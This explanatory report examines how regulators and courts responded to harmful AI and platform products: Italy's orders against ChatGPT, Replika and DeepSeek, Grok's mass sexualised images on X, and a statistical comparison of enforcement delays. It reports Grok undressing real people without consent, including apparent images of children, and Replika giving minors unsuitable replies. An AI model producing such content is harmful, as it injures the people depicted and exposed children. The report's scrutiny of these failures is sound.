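In March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. It fined the company 19 months later, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante also issued emergency orders against Replika, a companion chatbot, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It based all three orders on the same article of the GDPR.

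| | ChatGPT | Replika | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 November 2022 | 2017 | November 2023 (website), January 2025 (app) |
| Emergency order | 30 March 2023 | 2 February 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Decision imposing a fine | 2 November 2024 | 10 April 2025 | None known |
| Months from order to fine | 19 | 26 | more than 22 |
| Fine | €15 million, annulled in March 2026 | €5 million, appealed | – |

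### Why Italy could act alone

The GDPR allows an authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer without using what people type into it, so for these products a limit amounts to a ban. In urgent cases the Garante's president can issue the order alone, but it lapses unless the authority's four-member board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed the ChatGPT order after nine days.

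Neither DeepSeek nor Luka, the American company behind Replika, had an EU establishment, so like Clearview they had no lead authority. The GDPR applied to them because they offered their chatbots to people in the EU, so Italy could act against them on its own territory. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's order against ChatGPT, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024.

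### ChatGPT leaves Italy for four weeks

The leak of 20 March 2023 involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante learned of it from the press, but its order covered much more than the leak. According to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante was also concerned that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

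The Garante had little evidence beyond press reports and what anyone could see on the website, but it did not need a long investigation to establish that the site had no age check. It issued the order first and then gave OpenAI 20 days to respond.

OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions and agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met the main ones by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and had given people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It had also added an age check.

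### What the ban did to programmers and investors

The ban gave economists an unusual chance to compare a country that suddenly lost a popular AI tool with neighbours that kept it. Several economists studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of each change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Output here means releases of finished versions of programs, which are fairly rare, and the figure covers only users who had listed an employer or other organisation. The same users' total activity on the site did not fall measurably.

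The two economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days after the ban. Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's code contained errors that beginners were slow to notice.

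*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite for beginners. The study tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by about 15% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, but did not change significantly among more experienced users.

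Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people produced over a much longer period. Kreitmeir and Raschky also classified about half of their sample as less experienced. The longer study is probably the better guide to the whole ban's effect on output, since four days is a short time in software work.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google's 100-point index of VPN searches in Italy was 52 points higher on the first working day of the ban than expected from the trend in other EU countries, and 21 points higher on average that week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%. Nobody has measured how many people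 got back into ChatGPT.

Evasion also complicates the estimates of lost output. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But the search data suggest that many people were looking for one that week. If they found one, losing ChatGPT completely would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

The ban may have affected investors too. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. That is a large gap for a four-week ban, and investors may have feared a longer one or further restrictions. A later article by the same team, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during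 the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

These studies measured the ban's negative effects but not how much it protected people's data or kept children away from unsuitable answers, so they cannot show whether it was worthwhile.

### The fine and the court in Rome

After ChatGPT's return, the Garante continued with the ordinary procedure. It had sent OpenAI questions in April 2023. It sent more in October and brought formal charges on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing on 11 April. The Garante reached its decision almost seven months later, on 2 November, and announced it on 20 December.

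The decision confirmed most of the original allegations, but its list of breaches did not include false information about people. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground before it began training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the leak to the Garante or run the information campaign the authority had ordered in April 2023. Besides the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers.

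OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, which says that a case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before the first authority has made a final decision.

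The Garante had sent Ireland its files on breaches that were still continuing, but argued that it could punish those that had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It added that finished and continuing breaches are not always easy to tell apart, so the distinction would make it uncertain which regulator was in charge and could split one case between two countries.

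The court did not examine the Garante's findings that OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It did not overturn the 2023 emergency order, and it accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open its case in January 2024. It noted that a national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases led by another country's authority, as Norway did against Meta.

The Garante lost the fine because it acted too slowly. It had almost eleven months between the leak and Ireland's recognition of the subsidiary, but it brought its charges with 20 days left. France had fined Google within eight months of a complaint, so a decision in time would have been difficult but possible.

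The judgment also lets a company under investigation in one country move the case by opening an office in another before the final decision, according to an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In principle this only changes the regulator, since Ireland can continue with the evidence that others have gathered. But the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal.

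### Replika

Replika lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante restricted it on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it restricted ChatGPT and 20 months before Megan Garcia brought the first American lawsuit over a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The Garante relied on press reports and its own tests of the app, and alleged that Replika gave children replies unsuitable for their age. Luka, the company that makes Replika, claimed to exclude minors but did nothing to check users' ages.

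Replika had been available for about five years by then, so the response was fast only when measured from the press reports. In June 2023 the Garante set conditions for lifting the restriction.

The Garante decided to fine Luka €5 million in April 2025, more than two years after the emergency order. According to its *AI* press release, the investigation confirmed the breaches alleged in February 2023. At that time Luka had not identified a legal ground for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check ages at registration or later. Luka had since only partly fixed the main problem for children. It had introduced an age check, but the Garante's technical tests found it still deficient in several respects.

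The Garante ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate investigation into how it trained the model behind Replika. Luka appealed, and no ruling appears to have followed. The argument that succeeded for OpenAI would help Luka only if it had acquired an EU establishment before the decision.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The companies had 20 days to reply but answered the next day, saying that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

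When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. The authority banned DeepSeek from using Italians' data that same day.

The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), draws mainly on the companies' reply and their published privacy policy. The policy was available only in English, did not give a legal ground for each use of data and confirmed that the data went to China. The companies had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU. The Garante evidently worked in a hurry, because the order describes the privacy policy as updated on 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued.

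This order went further than the one against ChatGPT. The full board adopted it, declared the use of data unlawful and made the ban "definitive", even though the investigation had just begun. It was therefore an infringement decision as well as an emergency measure, but no fine is known to have followed.

The order against DeepSeek changed little. The app had already disappeared, perhaps because of the Garante's questions. TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* reported that the authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, did not know whether they were the reason. After the ban, the website stayed open and people who had already installed the app could still use it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the breach, but had no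 legal power to make them block the site. Italian law does provide for such blocking against pirated football broadcasts and illegal gambling.

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, had more success with DeepSeek. In April 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered commitments, which the authority accepted on 16 December (AGCM, 2025). The company promised warnings in Italian and an Italian version of its terms for visitors from Italy, the first time it had adapted its site to a particular country. It had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, and the Garante's ban was still in force. DeepSeek could be fined up to €10 million if it breaks its promises, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following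 probe* (2026).

### Quick changes or blunt instruments?

The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Garante with forcing changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. The timing supports this for the training opt-out and the age check, which OpenAI introduced within four weeks to return to Italy. OpenAI had already set up its Irish subsidiary before the ban, so the ban cannot have started the company's move to establish itself in Europe, which the Forum suggests was a result of regulatory pressure. AGCM found DeepSeek's website accessible in Italy, which contradicts the Forum's claim that the Garante effectively excluded DeepSeek from the country.

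*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the ChatGPT ban a "flawed regulatory endeavour" and argues that the Garante did not account for how generative AI differs from other technology. This is a reasonable criticism of the demands about false information, since a trained model is harder to correct than a database entry. It is less convincing for the age check and the privacy notice, which any website could add.

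OpenAI also had more reason to obey than DeepSeek did. It had paying subscribers and was preparing to establish itself in the EU, while DeepSeek's chatbot was free and the company had no office outside China. OpenAI received a list of conditions it could meet in weeks, but DeepSeek's order contained no such list, and the company would probably have had to change where it stored its data to comply. When AGCM asked mainly for clearer information, DeepSeek agreed.

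Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told The Star that DeepSeek could change its interface and terms fairly easily, but that technical improvements were "harder to guarantee". Similarly, the ChatGPT order led to notices and forms within a month, but more than three and a half years later no final ruling has settled whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on Italians' data.

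## Grok's sexualised images on X

In 11 days around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok posted an estimated three million sexualised images on X, many of them after users asked it to undress people in photographs. X limited the feature before Ofcom, the British communications regulator, or the European Commission opened a formal case. Eleven months later, neither had decided whether X broke the law. A Dutch foundation got a binding order against Grok from an Amsterdam court much sooner.

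### The first four weeks

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use in its own app, on its website or on X. On X, they can mention Grok's account in a public post and get a public reply. On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that Grok could edit images posted on X, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users could start altering any picture on the site with one click on "Edit image with Grok", and Grok did not check whether the person in the picture had agreed.

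Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Most of the other January dates below come from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

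| Date | Event | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Musk announces the editing feature | 0 |
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate | 4 |
| 3 January | Reuters reports a "flood" of nearly nude images; India demands that X act | 5 |
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | 7 |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | 10 |
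| 9 January | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users | 11 |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | 12 |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access to Grok | 13 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer undress real people | 16 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens proceedings | 28 |

The harm became known within days of starting because Grok posted the images publicly, where the women concerned and journalists could see them. Harm in private conversations with companion chatbots took much longer to discover.

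Regulators also reacted within days, but their first steps did not restrict Grok. Ofcom asked how X was protecting British users. The Commission's order of 8 January extended an existing duty to keep documents until the end of 2026, which preserved evidence.

Indonesia's block appears to have been the first binding measure against Grok itself. Malaysia said its restriction would last until Grok had effective safeguards. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X gave assurances. A national block can keep local users off Grok, but it does not stop someone abroad from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo.

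X had begun to limit the feature before either block. Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January, and the Dutch court dates it to about 9 January, perhaps because of the time difference between California and Europe. It is unclear why X did so. Ofcom's deadline was about to expire, India's government was dissatisfied with the company's first answer, and the press was reporting many complaints from victims. But X was also benefiting from the extra traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

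Apple and Google could have acted too, since their app stores distributed X and Grok. Three US senators asked them on 9 January to enforce their rules against such content. Neither had removed Grok by late January, although they had removed similar apps from other developers, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### How researchers counted the images

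The estimate of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. It then applied these proportions to the total, as shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

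- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The CCDH published the second figure as 23,338, but it rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The sampling error for the three million figure is only about 1%.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more for that larger figure. The CCDH included realistic images of people in sexual positions, with sexual fluids, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a picture like Musk's own would have counted. The group did not look at users' prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images Grok had created from scratch. It also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. It is unclear how many classifications a person checked. A spokesperson told South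 West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", while MLex described the classification as AI-assisted.

Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They took the total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to identify images containing women and the other to judge whether the images were sexual. The journalists then had a selection checked by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images over nine days, were sexualised images of women.

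The two estimates are compatible, since the lower one covers a shorter period and leaves out men. Neither measures how many images were made without consent, or how many people were harmed, since one woman could appear in many images. Both also omit images users made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so Grok's total output of sexualised images was higher than the number posted publicly, by an unknown amount.

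Even with these limits, the scale was unusual. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The forum took years to collect them, though sexual videos are not equivalent to pictures of people in bikinis.

### How far X's restrictions worked

The restriction to paying users greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but it also made undressing strangers in images a paid feature. After X added further restrictions on 14 January, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app or website.

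Removing the images also took time. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that an image could remain available at its direct URL even after X removed the post.

On 16 January, *The Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper was also able to post such a video on X and saw no sign of moderation. xAI later told the Dutch court that it had strengthened its safeguards for children around 4 January and those for real people in revealing clothing by 20 January, worldwide.

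In a test on 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. Grok did not check whether that person had consented. Three days earlier, lawyers for xAI and X had categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. They said they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok on X had refused them.

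A few successful tests cannot show how often Grok still produced these images, and nobody appears to have repeated the January counts. The evidence suggests that X ended the mass public posting between 8 and 14 January, 10 to 16 days after it began, but that determined users could still make such images in March. It is unclear when, or whether, people effectively stopped making them in private.

### A Dutch court acts first

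*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were too slow to keep up with the harm. Offlimits wrote to xAI and X on 4 February, got no reply, and applied for an urgent ruling on 19 February. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March, 35 days after the application and 87 days after the harm began. Jahangir calls the ruling the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content.

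The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent. He also prohibited it from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks these rules, though for X's American company this ban depends only on the first rule. Each of the three companies in the case faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

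The companies agreed that Grok should not produce such images, so the judge only had to decide whether their safeguards worked well enough to make an order unnecessary. The companies maintained that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that no safeguard could be 100% effective. They had not tested requests involving minors, because such tests are illegal. Their explanation of the January measures apparently did not cover Grok's standalone app. These points, together with Offlimits' tests, left enough doubt for an urgent order.

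xAI also argued that users create the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. This spared him a long inquiry into liability.

The legal route also helped, because the GDPR allows people to sue a company in their own country. Offlimits, unlike the complainants against Meta, therefore did not have to wait for the Irish regulator, X's usual lead authority.

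The reach of the order is uncertain. It protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) interprets it as a worldwide ban on the undressing function, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. Clearview used the difficulty of telling where people live as an excuse for deleting nothing, whereas xAI risks a penalty if Grok undresses a photo of even one Dutch resident. There appears to be no public record of whether xAI has complied or paid a penalty. The order is interim, and a full trial could reach a different result.

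Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is seeking a similar order. She sued xAI in the High Court in June after users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. In July, she asked the court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Ofcom and the Commission take longer

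Ofcom opened its case a week after first contacting X. It promised to give the investigation the highest priority, and on 15 January it said its staff were "working round the clock" (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, even before the investigation ends.

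The Act does not cover every chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. X's January restrictions had not covered Grok's app and website either.

On 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to concentrate on illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without making findings on them. Officials had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes open pornography on X, but the problem was not directly connected with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, the British equivalent of preliminary findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*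 (2026). It promised another update by the end of the year and has also asked for stronger interim powers.

The European Commission knew about possible problems with Grok before the editing feature existed. On 19 September 2025 it sent X questions about the chatbot, including some about antisemitic posts from earlier that year, IT-Online reported. On 5 January 2026 a Commission spokesperson called the new images "illegal" and "appalling", but the Commission did not open proceedings until three weeks later.

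According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. This includes whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before the launch. The answer depends partly on whether the images are illegal, but also on X's internal decisions and on what a reasonable platform would have done. A user who posts a sexual image of a child may clearly have broken the law, but that does not establish whether X broke the Digital Services Act.

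The Commission had threatened TikTok Lite with an interim order within days over a missing assessment. In the Grok case, X had already restricted the feature when proceedings opened, which weakened the argument for urgency. But the Dutch tests in March showed that the restrictions were incomplete, and the Commission still does not appear to have issued an interim order.

| Who acted | Start in 2026 | Position on 5 December 2026 |
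|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January | No judgment known |
| Ofcom | 12 January | Case narrowed, no provisional notice known |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | No court ruling known |
| European Commission | 26 January | No decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | No decision known |
| Offlimits | 19 February | Interim order on 26 March |
| Jess Asato | June | No ruling known |

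The Irish inquiry concerns the use of personal data to make the images. The British and Canadian privacy regulators are also investigating. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating on the day of X's second set of restrictions. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such case against a user. If xAI wins, the man may have to pay, but that would not decide whether the company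 should have prevented the images.

### A new ban before a decision under the old law

An EU ban on "nudification" tools, AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material. No European regulator is known to have issued an infringement decision over Grok's images by that date. The Amsterdam judge had applied older law, but only in an interim order.

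The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. They agreed on a common text on 7 May, and the ban took effect 338 days after the launch of Grok's editing feature. Legislators were much quicker than with the original AI Act, partly because they could attach the ban to a bill already under negotiation.

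The ban applies to tools designed for such images and to other AI systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Grok would presumably fall into the second group. The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of a person in sexually explicit activities. It would probably exclude many of the bikini pictures in the January counts, although the Dutch order could cover some of them because it forbids even partial undressing.

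Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argues that removing images after the harm is "not nearly enough". The EU ban on AI nudification apps lets authorities act against the tool before anyone shares an image. It also covers private use and small websites, while the Commission's case against X concerns Grok only as part of a very large platform. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that people can also go to court themselves, which means they don't have to wait for a regulator.

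Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks how regulators will handle more disputed harms, such as disinformation or addictive design, if they cannot act effectively on material that is so plainly illegal.

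Her argument is strong for Grok on X. The duty to assess risks already existed. Grok's omission from three reports should be easier to prove than the effect of millions of images, though X may dispute that the reports had to cover it. The Amsterdam order shows that a judge could act on existing law within weeks. The case for the ban is stronger for standalone tools, because a duty on large platforms does little about them.

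Enforcing the ban against those tools will be difficult. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. It is too soon to judge enforcement from one morning, but the sites' main safeguard appeared to be a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

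For the same investigation, journalists uploaded an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Nobody was harmed because the person wasn't real, but for the same reason the test could not prove that the sites would undress a real person without consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test them with donated pictures.

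On 2 December the Commission also used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. It had not yet enforced the Act over Grok.

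## The delays compared

Six of the thirteen harms described so far led to a binding measure within about four months of exposure. Five others continued for between 21 months and seven and a half years before any authority imposed a binding measure on the company, and two have still not led to one.

### Thirteen harms side by side

Each row below covers one harm, whichever authority acted on it. The first binding measure is the first order, fine or set of binding commitments from any authority or court anywhere, so the Grok row uses Indonesia's block and the Clearview row uses Australia's order. The figures in brackets are months from exposure, then months from onset. A plus sign marks an open case, where the figure is the time elapsed by 5 December 2026.

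| Harm | Onset | Exposure | Opening | First binding measure | Infringement decision | Effective stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images on X | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 (under 1 / under 1) | Open (11+ / 11+) | Jan 2026, mass posting only |
| ChatGPT and Italians' data | Nov 2022 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 (under 1 / 4) | Nov 2024 (19 / 23) | Partly, Apr 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Nov 2023 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 (under 1 / 14) | Jan 2025 (under 1 / 14) | None for the website |
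| Replika | 2017 | About Jan 2023 | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 (about 1 / about 65) | Apr 2025 (about 27 / about 90) | Incomplete in Apr 2025 |
| WhatsApp's chatbot rule | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 (2 / 2) | Open (13+ / 13+) | About Jun 2026 in the EU |
| TikTok Lite | Spring 2024 | Apr 2024 | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024 (4 / 4) | None, closed with commitments | Apr 2024 |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | Nov 2022 | Aug 2025 | By Jun 2026 | Open (15+ / 48+) | Open (15+ / 48+) | Unknown |
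| Clearview AI | About 2017 | Jan 2020 | Jul 2020 | Oct 2021 (21 / about 51) | Oct 2021 (21 / about 51) | None |
| Character.AI and teenagers | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 | Dec 2024 | Open (25+ / 50+) | Open (25+ / 50+) | Nov 2025, if age checks worked |
| Cambridge Analytica | Mid-2014 | Dec 2015 | Mar 2018 (FTC) | Oct 2018 (34 / 52) | Oct 2018 (34 / 52) | About spring 2015 |
| X's checkmarks | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2025 (37 / 37) | Dec 2025 (37 / 37) | Unknown |
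| Meta's advertising | May 2018 | May 2018 | 2018 | Dec 2022 (55 / 55) | Dec 2022 (55 / 55) | Nov 2023 |
| Google Shopping | Jan 2008 | Nov 2009 | Nov 2010 | Jun 2017 (91 / 113) | Jun 2017 (91 / 113) | Sep 2017 |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. For the chatbots, onset is the product's launch, although the harmful replies may have begun later. Exposure in the Cambridge Analytica case is the first *Guardian* report, not the 2018 scandal. Italy's decision against OpenAI counts even though a court annulled it, because the table measures how long the authority took. The table omits the cases of Broadcom, Temu, AliExpress and Meta's scam advertisements because it is unclear when the harms began or became public.

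The thirteen cases were chosen because they are instructive, not at random. Several pair a slow procedure with a fast one, which partly explains why the delays fall into two groups. The medians below describe only these thirteen cases and are of little use for predicting how long the next one will take.

### Why the open cases matter

Eleven of the harms have led to a binding measure, and their median delay from exposure is four months. Eight have led to an infringement decision, with a median of about 31 months. Both medians exclude the open cases, which makes them too low.

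Suppose, for example, that an authority has six cases. It decided four of them after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, and two are still open after 18 and 30 months. The median of the four decided cases is 18 months. Even if the authority decided both open cases now, the median of all six would be 21 months, and it would be higher if both took longer.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses what is known about the open cases without guessing when they will end. At each date on which a decision falls, it takes the cases still under observation and works out what share of them remained undecided. It then multiplies these shares together:

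S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the estimated share of cases still undecided after t months, n is the number of cases under observation just before each decision date, and d is the number decided on that date. A case that is still undecided counts in n for as long as it has been open, then drops out.

| Month | Under observation | What happens | Share still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
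| 6 | 6 | One decision | 5/6 = 83% |
| 12 | 5 | One decision | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 18 | 4 | One open case drops out | 67% |
| 24 | 3 | One decision | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The share first falls below half at 24 months, so the estimated median is 24 months instead of 18.

With the real cases, the correction is much larger. After the six quick measures, 7 of the 13 harms, or 54%, still had no binding measure. The case of ChatGPT and teenagers drops out of the calculation at 15 months, which leaves six harms under observation. Australia's order against Clearview at 21 months then reduces the share without a measure to 54% × 5/6 = 45%. Because this is the first time the share falls below half, the median delay from exposure to the first binding measure is 21 months, five times the median for the finished cases alone.

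That result is fragile because no measures fall between four and 21 months. The date of exposure in the Cambridge Analytica case is disputed. If it were March 2018, the British fine would come after seven months, and the median for all thirteen harms would drop from 21 months to seven. The two groups in the table are therefore more informative than any median.

The median delay to an infringement decision varies less. It is about 31 months, but rises to 34 when the open cases are included and falls to 27 with the later date for Cambridge Analytica. This calculation leaves out TikTok Lite because that case ended in commitments and can no longer lead to an infringement decision.

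Kaplan–Meier also assumes that an open case has the same prospects as other cases that have lasted as long. That is doubtful for Character.AI, which settled the first family's suit before trial and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so a court may never rule on what its chatbots did.

### Counting from onset

| Median delay in months | Finished cases only | With open cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to first binding measure | 4 | 21 |
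| Exposure to infringement decision | About 31 | 34 |
| Onset to first binding measure | 37 | About 51 |
| Onset to infringement decision | About 52 | About 52 |

Replika's delay depends the most on the starting date. Italy restricted it about a month after the press reports but more than five years after its launch, so measuring from launch turns one of the fastest cases into one of the slowest. Outsiders had trouble seeing what Replika and Clearview did, because companion chatbots talk to people in private and Clearview worked in secret. The delay hardly changes for Grok, WhatsApp, TikTok Lite, X's checkmarks and Meta's advertising, where outsiders could see the conduct almost as soon as it began.

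In this group, binding regulatory action typically came about four years after the harm began. Faster procedures could remove only part of that delay, because for several products much of it passed before the harm became public.

### How long competition cases take

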